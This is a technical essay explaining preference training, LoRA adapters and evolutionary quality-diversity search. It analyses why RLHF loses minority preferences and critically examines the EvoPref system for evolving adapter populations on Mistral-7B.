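# Evolving populations of language-model adapters for alignment: what coverage of behaviours can and cannot guarantee

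## Preference training, adapters and evolutionary search

Preference training uses human comparisons between answers to change how a language model responds. It usually produces one model, tuned to one score. But people disagree about what a good answer is, and some researchers have tried keeping many variants instead. They keep a population of adapters, which are small add-ons to a single frozen model, and use an evolutionary algorithm to spread them over a range of behaviours. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) built such a system in *EvoPref*. The idea combines two fields that developed separately and have different vocabularies.

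Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference training as one of three methods used after pretraining. Instruction tuning teaches a model the question-and-answer format, preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning trains on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Recent recipes often train a set of specialists (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) but then teach a single final model to imitate them all.

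### From comparisons to a reward

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt, an answer that a labeller preferred, and an answer that the labeller rejected. A pair gives the order of two answers but no distance between them. To get numbers, developers train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The training rests on an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

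P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the first answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these percentages fit the labellers' choices as closely as possible. Only gaps matter, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, and adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the percentages, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A single function r represents all the labellers. It is a proxy score, an automatic measurement used in place of what people want.

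The language model then trains against this score, with a penalty for drifting from where it began:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that π gives to answers have moved from those of π_ref, and it is zero when the two agree. The number β sets how strongly this movement is penalised, so a large β keeps the model near its start and a small one lets it move further to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model may settle on a single high-reward answer.

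The exact solution to this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the starting model splits evenly between two answers whose rewards differ by 1. The trained model gives the higher-reward answer 73% of the time with β = 1, and 99.995% of the time with β = 0.1. This amplification can lead to preference collapse, in which a trained model neglects minority preferences in favour of the majority's.

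Two common shortcuts are DPO (Rafailov and colleagues) and ORPO (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024). DPO rearranges the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the shift in the model's probabilities, then fits the model directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. ORPO also removes the starting model from the formula. It combines ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers with a penalty that grows as the odds of the rejected answer rise relative to those of the preferred one.

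### Adapters

All of these methods can update every weight in the model, but then each variant is a full-sized copy, and a population of a few dozen becomes very expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) gets around this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the original weights frozen and add a correction to some of the matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. Their product has the same shape as W₀, but training adjusts only the r × (d + k) numbers in B and A. Hu and colleagues assume that fine-tuning changes a model in fairly simple ways, which a low-rank product can capture. In some of their tests on GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the correction starts at zero. "Adapter" here means such a set of B and A matrices,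 though Hu and colleagues reserve the word for an older design that inserts extra layers.

The sizes are easy to work out for Mistral-7B, the base model in EvoPref. EvoPref's adapters have rank 16 and correct the query and value matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, the part that moves information between positions in a text. According to *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), the model has 32 layers and an internal width of 4,096. The query matrix maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096, while the value matrix maps 4,096 numbers to only 1,024 because the model's 32 query heads share 8 value heads of width 128.

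- Query: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072
- Value: 16 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 81,920
- All layers: 32 × (131,072 + 81,920) = 6,815,744

That is about 6.8 million numbers, or roughly 0.1% of the model. At two bytes per number, an adapter takes about 14 megabytes, and a thousand adapters need about as much storage as the base model. Hu and colleagues report that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Swapping one adapter for another is also quick. A component called the router is still needed to choose which adapter answers a given user or prompt.

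### Variation and selection

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly applies variation and selection. Variation makes new candidates, either by mutation (copying a candidate and changing it at random) or by crossover (combining two parents). Selection then keeps some candidates and drops the rest according to a score called fitness. For adapters, the simplest mutation adds a little Gaussian noise to the numbers in B and A.

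DPO and ORPO compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights improves the training objective fastest, and adjust the weights in that direction. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score, which can come from anything that grades answers, including a yes-or-no classifier through which no gradient passes. But without a gradient to indicate which mutations will help, each new adapter has to answer a batch of prompts, and something has to grade the answers, to find out whether its mutation was an improvement. With 6.8 million numbers to perturb, that could be a serious handicap.

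Evolving a population does not by itself keep it varied. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, observe that evolutionary algorithms tend to converge early on one or a few good solutions, even when they use techniques meant to preserve diversity. If the aim is a spread of behaviours, selection itself has to reward spread. Two well-established methods do this, and they differ in what they keep.

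### The best trade-offs

Multi-objective search starts from several objectives, scores that the search tries to raise, and does not add them up. Take five invented adapters:

| Adapter | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.8 |

One adapter dominates another if it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because it scores higher on both objectives. C dominates E because they tie on helpfulness and C scores higher on harmlessness. No adapter dominates A, B or C, because switching from one of these to another raises one score and lowers the other. The scores of these three adapters form the Pareto front, the set of score combinations that no available adapter dominates.

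A single score hides this choice in its weights. B scores higher if the developers weight helpfulness and harmlessness equally, but A scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.70, if they put 80% of the weight on helpfulness. Fixing the weights before the search is therefore close to choosing the adapter in advance. Multi-objective search returns the whole front, so the developers can choose afterwards.

### The best of each kind

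D and E belong off the front if only those two scores matter. But suppose D is the only one of the five adapters that gives short, blunt answers, and some users want those. To keep D, the search needs a descriptor, which measures what kind of behaviour an adapter shows, separately from how good it is. Quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of each of many kinds, and its standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced. In one of their examples, the search looks for the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight, such as tall and heavy or tall and light.

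MAP-Elites could store the adapters in a grid, called the archive, using two descriptors, answer length and tone, each divided into three bands. Each of the nine cells holds at most one adapter. MAP-Elites also needs a single quality score, which could be the average of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The search begins by placing some starting adapters. A (average 0.60) gives long, blunt answers and goes into that cell. D (0.60) is short and blunt, and E (0.60) is short and warm. B and C both turn out to be warm and of medium length, so they compete for one cell, and B (0.70) beats C (0.65). Four cells are now full. Then the algorithm repeats a loop:

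1. Pick a parent at random from the filled cells.
2. Copy it and mutate the copy.
3. Measure the copy's score and its descriptors.
4. Find the cell for those descriptors. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy beats the occupant, and otherwise throw it away.

Say the first parent is D, and its mutated copy F gives short answers in a neutral tone and scores 0.50. That is worse than everything else in the archive, but the short-and-neutral cell is empty, so F stays. The next parent is B. Its copy G has lost some length and lands in the short-and-warm cell with 0.66, where it replaces E. The third parent is A, whose copy is still long and blunt and scores only 0.58, so it goes. After three rounds the archive holds five adapters:

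| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | D, 0.60 | empty | A, 0.60 |
| Neutral | F, 0.50 | empty | empty |
| Warm | G, 0.66 | B, 0.70 | empty |

G shows something that matters in practice, which is that a good occupant for one cell may descend from a parent in another. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of some of their final solutions and found lineages that wandered through many regions of the map. They tested the algorithm on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina", with 20 runs per method and equal numbers of evaluations. MAP-Elites beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, an earlier quality-diversity method and random sampling on every measure, including the quality of the single best network. One detail from the same test is less flattering to filled cells as a sign of success: random sampling came second on how many cells it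 filled. (The authors called these results preliminary.)

MAP-Elites can be applied to more than robots and models. In *DÉJÀQ*, Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) fill an archive with mathematics problems, sorted by the setting of the story, and train a language model on them. Whatever the archive contains, the user chooses the descriptors, and each extra one multiplies the number of cells. With three bands per descriptor, two descriptors make 9 cells and ten make 59,049.

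### Where the two searches part

Multi-objective search looks for the best trade-offs between objectives, while MAP-Elites looks for the best solution of each kind. On the toy adapters, they give different results. MAP-Elites keeps D, even though B dominates it, because no other adapter is short and blunt. It discards C, which is on the Pareto front, because C shares a cell with B and has a lower average. C is the most harmless adapter, so a developer who wanted that one would not find it in the MAP-Elites archive.

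The line between the two is less firm than this suggests. In *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) recast the search for the best of each kind as a trade-off among perhaps 10,000 objectives, one for each target behaviour. An adapter does well on an objective if it has high quality and behaves much like that target. Once "good at being short and blunt" counts as an objective, B no longer dominates D. The distinction therefore depends largely on what the designer treats as an objective and what as a kind.

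Lin and colleagues also warn that variety among solutions does not guarantee variety in behaviour. For adapters, this means that two can differ greatly in their 6.8 million parameters and still produce much the same answers. The search can identify new behaviour only through the descriptors, which capture only the differences that somebody chose to measure.

Now suppose the search runs until all nine cells are full. Each cell then holds an adapter whose measured behaviour fell there and whose measured score is at least as high as that of any other adapter the search tried in that cell. That adapter may not be the best one possible. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) treats filling every cell and finding the best solution for every cell as separate goals, and one can take far longer than the other. An empty cell could mean that no adapter fits it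 or that the search missed one. The scores are also proxies, and somebody chose the grid. What can we conclude from a filled map about the adapters in it and the people they are supposed to serve?

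## Why training on one reward loses minority preferences

The case for keeping a population of adapters starts from the claim that a single trained model ends up serving the majority and neglecting everyone else. Guo and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent, which they say follows one path through the possible weights and settles at a single local optimum, so a search that explores more widely should do better. But the same collapse occurs in a toy example with only two answers and no particular search method.

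### A 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reward model fits their choices exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap Δ = r(A) − r(B) then satisfies σ(Δ) = 0.6, so:

Δ = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

So far nothing has gone wrong. The reward model contains the split, and anyone could read the 60% back out of it.

Now the language model trains against this reward. Let p be the chance that it gives A, and p₀ the chance that the starting model gives A. With two answers, reward minus the drift penalty comes to:

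p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B) − β × [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

At the best p the derivative is zero, which gives:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + Δ/β

In terms of odds, this is a multiplication:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × 1.5^(1/β)

If the starting model splits evenly, its odds are 1. With β = 1 the trained model's odds are 1.5 to 1, so it gives A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1 they are 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7 to 1, and it gives A 98.3% of the time. (Guo and colleagues use β = 0.1 for their DPO baseline.)

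Any optimiser that solves this problem, whether gradient-based or evolutionary, ends at 98.3%. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the general point that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the optimal solution itself has little variety. The 2026 version of the paper adds that this holds "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

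The 98% may not be a mistake, though. A model that always gives A pleases 60% of people, while one that gives everyone A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time pleases only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If the model knows nothing about who is asking, collapsing to A therefore pleases more people. Matching the split has other merits (someone who asks several times will probably see both answers), but pleasing many more people requires knowing more about each person. Two adapters would please everybody if a router always picked the right one for each person.

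Training can lose the answer the 40% prefer because the reward averages over people, the drift penalty is weak, or the search follows a single path. Each of these causes has a different remedy.

### One reward for everybody

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects a labeller's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the labeller's identity. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Low-income customers rely on that information, but pooled feedback trains the chatbot to give less of it.

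Suppose 80% of the students lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it then gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons favour the answer that leaves the grant out, so that answer's reward is higher by ln 4. If the chatbot is equally likely to mention or omit the grant before training, and β = 0.1, the odds against mentioning it after training are 4¹⁰ to 1, so it does so about once in a million answers.

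If the low-income students instead gain only 1 point, mentioning the grant is worth −0.6 on average, so leaving it out is right. Yet the comparisons are the same as before, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that sees only comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data, so a better optimiser would not solve the problem.

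What the pooled comparisons do give, they show, is a ranking by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. (The proof assumes unlimited data and labellers who compare every pair equally often.) With two answers this is majority rule, but with three it can differ:

| Rankings that labellers report | A's average | B's average | C's average |
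|---|---|---|---|
| 60% say A > B > C, 40% say B > A > C | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| 60% say A > B > C, 40% say B > C > A | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A gets the highest reward in the first row and B gets it in the second, although 60% still prefer A to B. B's supporters could cause this change by pretending to like A least, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers may have such an incentive to misreport. So a pooled reward can favour a minority's first choice, depending on which other answers are in the comparison.

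Pooling is fairly harmless when disagreement is just noise that affects every answer alike, because the learned ranking then agrees with average benefit. It does more harm when labellers follow different instructions, as in HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Guo and colleagues also train on. Half of its comparisons record which answer is more helpful, and the other half record which is more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each test paired a safe answer with a harmful one.

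| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on pooled preferences is a compromise that nobody chose. This is good evidence for keeping objectives separate, but not for evolving the models, because a developer could keep helpfulness and harmlessness separate and still train every model by gradient descent.

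### The drift penalty

In the 60/40 example, a small β caused the damage, but raising β only holds the model closer to its starting point. With β = 10 and an even start, the model gives A 51% of the time, which is further from 60% than with β = 1.

Real starting models are not even, either. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, who introduced the term preference collapse, treat this as the main problem. In the odds formula, whatever lean the starting model has multiplies the lean in the reward. For the same 60/40 population, that gives:

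| Starting model gives A | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

If the starting model gives the answer that most people prefer 10% of the time and β = 1, the trained model gives it 14% of the time, so here the majority loses. If the starting model never gives B, the trained model won't give it at any value of β. Xiao and colleagues stress that this bias remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Replacing KL with another measure of drift from the same family does not remove it.

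Xiao and colleagues looked for the effect in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B by generating two answers to each prompt. The starting models' relative probabilities for the two were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were much more spread out. They suspect that length is partly responsible. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces a model writes one at a time), so a long answer is almost always far less probable than a short one. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because many different long answers can express the same opinion, and the opinion may be common even if each wording is rare.

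In theory, lowering β is worse for minorities. Xiao and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.1 a majority of over 70% becomes over 99%, and with no penalty a majority of 51% is enough for the model to give A every time. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum leaves some probability on every answer the starting model can give, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. That probability can still be tiny. In the 60/40 example with β = 0.01, B appears about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ answers.

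A weak KL penalty causes a further problem when the model cannot represent the ideal solution, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Suppose the model can reach only two policies. One gives varied answers, 95% of them valid, at a KL distance of 1 from the starting model. The other repeats a single kind of answer, 99% valid, at a distance of 5. With a penalty weight of β, their scores are 0.95 − β and 0.99 − 5β, so the repetitive policy scores higher whenever β is below 0.01, even though it improves validity by only four percentage points. This might matter particularly for low-rank adapters, which can represent fewer policies than full fine-tuning can.

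Strengthening the penalty also has a drawback. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that variety keeps declining without a drift penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. No single value of β is safe either, because only the ratio of the reward gap to β affects the result. A larger β corrects for a reward model that exaggerates the gaps between answers, and a smaller β corrects for one that understates them.

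### One search path

Gradient descent getting stuck in a local optimum does not explain the 60/40 example. The penalised objective is strictly concave in the answer probabilities, so it has only one peak. The same may not hold for a real network, because training adjusts weights rather than probabilities and stops long before it reaches an ideal solution. But Guo and colleagues offer little direct evidence that training gets stuck. They support their claim that fine-tuning frequently ends in poor local optima by citing Cui and Yao's 2024 case study of adapting the Mixtral model to Chinese.

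There is a better argument that the path matters, and it concerns ties. Take two equally good answers with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and a model that currently gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so each good answer is 0.2 above average. In the analysis by Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, training pushes each answer up by its advantage times its current probability. That is 0.10 for the first good answer and 0.06 for the second. The commoner one pulls ahead although it is no better, and its lead increases its next push. (If all three answers tied, every advantage would be zero and nothing would move.)

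Sinha and colleagues attribute the loss of minority preferences to the objective, expected reward, and say that the choice of optimiser makes no difference. But their proof covers an idealised form of gradient training. Once the bad answer is gone, any mixture of the two good ones earns the same expected reward, so the path training takes, not the objective, determines which one wins.

GRPO is a common reinforcement-learning method that scores each sampled answer against others from the same group. In another test, on a small grid world with four equally good regions, a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness. A population could plausibly help by keeping one member in each region. Selection would still need to reward spread, since ordinary evolutionary algorithms also tend to converge on a few solutions.

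Optimisers can also differ in practice because training is finite. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. Training on school mathematics with GRPO made the model's word choices on a science test substantially less random, while training with evolution strategies left their randomness largely unchanged. On average, GRPO improved first attempts more. But with 16 or 32 attempts per question, the GRPO model solved fewer questions than the untrained model, and the evolved model solved more. This is the best evidence here for Guo and colleagues' suspicion of gradients, although it concerns questions with one right answer, not preferences that people disagree about.

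Guo and colleagues' experiment allows a rough test. The baseline CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that maximises a single weighted sum of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It covers 72.5% of their 50 prompt clusters, against 70.0% for ORPO, the best gradient method on this measure, and 82.5% for EvoPref. Switching from gradients to evolution while keeping one objective is associated with a gain of 2.5 points. The other 10 points separate CMA-ES from EvoPref, which are both evolutionary. Guo and colleagues more or less concede this in a footnote, where they write that the key distinction is between single-objective search, whether by gradients or evolution, and multi-objective search that preserves diversity.

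### How much variety models lose

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, compared Llama-3-8B before and after alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They sampled ten answers per prompt, using open-ended prompts from real chats, and grouped answers with the same meaning. The base model averaged 8.13 groups per prompt and the aligned model 2.58. Quality rose from 1.28 to 7.62 on a reward model's scale.

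That comparison does not locate the loss within alignment. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could do so because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, released a copy after each training stage. They tested 13 of these models on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt, and measured how far the answers differed in meaning. The Think models reason at length before they answer, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety:

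| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers without any reward. Karouzos and colleagues link the steep fall in Think to its examples, which came from only two teacher models. Instruct learned from more sources and lost less at that stage, though the comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model. The 23 points that Instruct lost during DPO most resemble the 60/40 example.

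This is a problem for all three explanations, because none of them involves imitation. It also matters for evolved adapters, because EvoPref starts from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has already been fine-tuned. Much of the variety may therefore be lost before the search begins.

RL-Zero does not fit the simple theory either. It trains with no drift penalty, which in theory should lose the most variety, yet it kept 93%. Presumably the training stopped far short of the ideal solution, and some tasks, such as creative writing, had no relevant reward.

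Some narrowing also happens while a model writes. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) finds that alignment sharply concentrates probability early in an answer. But when Yang replaced the model's own opening with random tokens, the number of plausible continuations jumped and then shrank again as the model kept writing, in both base and aligned models.

### When narrowing helps

Some of the variety in a model's answers comes from mistakes, so a model that stops giving wrong answers will give fewer different answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo base model is right 56% of the time and Think is right 93% of the time. RL-Zero kept its variety but scored only 50% to 61%.

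Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss in variety remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% remained, so most of the loss there was among correct answers.

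The base model wrote about 6.9 effectively different stories per prompt, while the Think and Instruct models wrote about 2.6. An automated judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge saw only one story from each model, so it could not detect that a trained model's next fifteen were much the same. Preference pairs have the same limitation, because each label compares two answers and doesn't measure the range of answers a model can give.

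Think lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics. These topics have no answer key, so nobody can tell how much of the loss was errors removed and how much was opinions lost. Karouzos and colleagues say their measures cannot identify which perspectives disappeared, and that a model could give highly varied answers while leaving out a viewpoint altogether. A model can also match its reward model's preferences more closely while its text becomes less varied. When Xiao and colleagues changed the penalty to improve this match in Llama-2-7B, the match improved, but entropy, a measure of randomness, fell from 1.05 to 0.79 at β = 1.

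## How EvoPref evolves a population of adapters

EvoPref tries to keep its population varied in two ways. It chooses parents with NSGA-II, a standard multi-objective evolutionary algorithm that favours adapters whose trade-offs between objectives are unlike those of other adapters. It also keeps a separate archive of adapters with different combinations of scores.

Two accounts of EvoPref appeared in May 2026, and they differ on most of the details. The paper by Guo and colleagues (the "paper version") describes the system more fully. The other account is part of Dongxin Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026; the "thesis version").

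### One generation of the paper version

The search starts with 32 adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, each with small random weights. It then runs for 50 generations, and each generation has the same steps:

1. Draw 256 prompts from HH-RLHF. All 32 adapters answer the same prompts, so none of them gets an easier test.
2. Give each adapter three scores between 0 and 1, for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.
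3. Offer each adapter to the archive.
4. Rank the population with NSGA-II and choose parents by small tournaments.
5. Make 32 children by adding Gaussian noise to copies of the parents. With a probability of 30%, also blend in an adapter from the archive.
6. Every tenth generation, adjust the size of the noise.

After the last generation, the search returns the whole archive.

The helpfulness score comes from a public reward model by OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. For harmlessness, Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, labels each answer safe or unsafe. The honesty score is accuracy on a fixed set of 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

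HH-RLHF contains about 170,000 human comparisons, but the search uses only the prompts, not the labellers' choices. Human preferences enter through the OpenAssistant model, which combines everyone's preferences into one score. If two people disagree about which of two answers is more helpful, none of the three scores reflects the disagreement. The search can therefore spread adapters between helpfulness and harmlessness, but it has no direct way to spread them between two ideas of helpfulness.

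### How NSGA-II ranks adapters

*A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced NSGA-II, which is designed to find good solutions that are well spread out. It ranks candidates by dominance and breaks ties by crowding distance, an estimate of how isolated a candidate is.

The ranking step is called non-dominated sorting. For each candidate, the algorithm counts how many others dominate it. Candidates with a count of zero form front 1. The algorithm then sets front 1 aside and lowers the counts of the candidates its members dominated. Candidates whose count is now zero form front 2, and the process repeats until every candidate has a front.

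Within a front, the algorithm sorts the candidates by each objective in turn and looks at the neighbours on either side:

crowding distance of i = Σₘ (fₘ(next above i) − fₘ(next below i)) / (fₘ(highest) − fₘ(lowest))

The sum runs over the objectives. Dividing by the range stops an objective with widely spread scores from counting more than the others. The candidates with the highest and lowest scores on any objective get an infinite distance.

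Take eight invented adapters, four parents and their four children, with room for only four in the next population:

| Adapter | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1 | infinite |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2 | not needed |
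| 8 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 3 | not needed |

Adapters 2, 3 and 4 dominate adapter 7, so it is not in front 1. Once front 1 is removed, no remaining adapter dominates adapter 7, so it goes in front 2. Adapter 8 goes in front 3 because adapter 7 dominates it too.

Front 1 has six members for four places, so NSGA-II uses crowding distance to choose which to keep. Both objectives have a range of 0.5 within the front. Adapter 2 sits between adapters 1 and 3, so its crowding distance is (0.90 − 0.65)/0.5 + (0.65 − 0.40)/0.5 = 1.0. Adapters 3 and 4 are close together and get 0.6 each. NSGA-II drops both and keeps 1, 2, 5 and 6.

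Dropping both leaves a gap in the middle, where helpfulness jumps from 0.50 to 0.75. If the distances were recomputed after adapter 3 was removed, adapter 4's would rise to 1.0, and adapter 5, at 0.8, would be the better one to drop. The largest gap would then be 0.20. But standard NSGA-II computes the distances only once, before it removes any candidates. *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) identifies this shortcut as a cause of large gaps in the fronts that NSGA-II finds. The distance formula also becomes less reliable with three or more objectives, and EvoPref has three.

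EvoPref uses the two rankings to choose parents. It picks two adapters at random, and the one in the better front becomes a parent. If both are in the same front, the one with the larger crowding distance becomes a parent. In the example, adapter 3 would beat adapter 7 because it is in a better front, and adapter 2 would beat adapter 3 because it has a larger crowding distance.

Guo and colleagues do not specify whether parents compete with their children for places in the next population. In Deb and colleagues' algorithm they do, as in the table, so a good parent can survive for many generations. EvoPref's pseudocode includes the tournament and the 32 children but not this competition. If the children simply replace their parents, a good adapter survives only if it gets into the archive. If parents do compete with their children, fair scoring requires the parents to answer the new generation's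 prompts too, which uses evaluations that could have gone to new candidates.

### An archive of scores

The archive is a 10 × 10 × 10 grid, and an adapter's three scores decide its cell:

cell = (⌊10 × helpfulness⌋, ⌊10 × harmlessness⌋, ⌊10 × honesty⌋)

The brackets mean rounding down, so an adapter with scores of 0.74, 0.81 and 0.55 maps to cell (7, 8, 5). The new adapter takes that cell if the cell is empty or if the new adapter dominates the one already there.

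EvoPref resembles MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites normally uses descriptors to choose the cell and a separate quality score to choose the winner within it, whereas EvoPref uses the same three scores for both. Its archive therefore stores different combinations of scores, which may or may not correspond to different kinds of behaviour.

Suppose one adapter gives short, blunt answers, another gives long, warm ones, and both score 0.74, 0.81 and 0.55. They compete for one cell, and the one that arrived first keeps it. Now suppose two adapters give almost identical answers, but one gets 59 of the TruthfulQA questions right and the other gets 60. They go into different cells, and the archive counts them as two discoveries. (Some of the differences between cells will also be noise in the scores.)

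Guo and colleagues read 100 sampled responses and report that some archive members gave concise, direct answers while others gave detailed, cautious ones. This is plausible, since caution probably raises the harmlessness score and directness may raise helpfulness. But the archive preserves a difference in style only where the three scores happen to reflect it.

The replacement rule also lets an adapter survive after others have beaten it on every score. For example, an early adapter that scores 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25 would stay in the archive until something in its own cell dominated it, even if hundreds of later adapters in other cells scored higher on all three. Meanwhile, it could serve as a crossover partner. An older method, PAES, also divides the space of scores into cells, but as Deb and colleagues describe it, a new solution that dominates archive members removes them whichever cells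 they are in. One sentence in Guo and colleagues' paper, which says that archive members survive unless new offspring dominate them, could mean that EvoPref does the same, but their pseudocode checks only the new adapter's cell.

The rule can also block late improvements within a cell. If the adapter in cell (7, 8, 5) scores 0.71, 0.82 and 0.51, a new adapter that scores 0.79, 0.81 and 0.59 cannot replace it. The new adapter is 0.08 better on the first and third scores but 0.01 worse on the second, so neither dominates the other. MAP-Elites avoids this problem because it compares a single quality score.

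Guo and colleagues say that typically 100 to 300 of the 1,000 cells fill up, because many cells lie in dominated regions, but nothing in the pseudocode keeps those regions empty. At most 271 cells can hold adapters that no other archive member dominates. If all three of a cell's numbers are one higher than another cell's, any adapter in the first cell dominates any adapter in the second. Each diagonal line of cells, along which all three numbers rise together, can therefore hold at most one non-dominated adapter, and the grid has 10³ − 9³ = 271 such lines. An archive with 300 adapters must include at least 29 that another member dominates, so anyone who wants to deploy the archive would have to filter it first.

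The reported contents do not fit the grid, either. Guo and colleagues say that the final archives hold 187 adapters on average and that 34% of these, or about 64, have helpfulness above 0.82 and harmlessness between 0.75 and 0.85. That region overlaps two bands of helpfulness, two of harmlessness and at most ten of honesty, so it includes at most 40 cells. Each cell holds one adapter, so 64 cannot fit. Either the archive they used differs from the one they describe, or the figures for its contents are wrong.

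### Averaging the factors

About ten of the 32 children in each generation (30%) also go through crossover. One parent comes from the population and the other from the archive. Each adapter changes a weight matrix by the product BA, and EvoPref blends the two factors separately:

A′ = γA₁ + (1 − γ)A₂

B′ = γB₁ + (1 − γ)B₂

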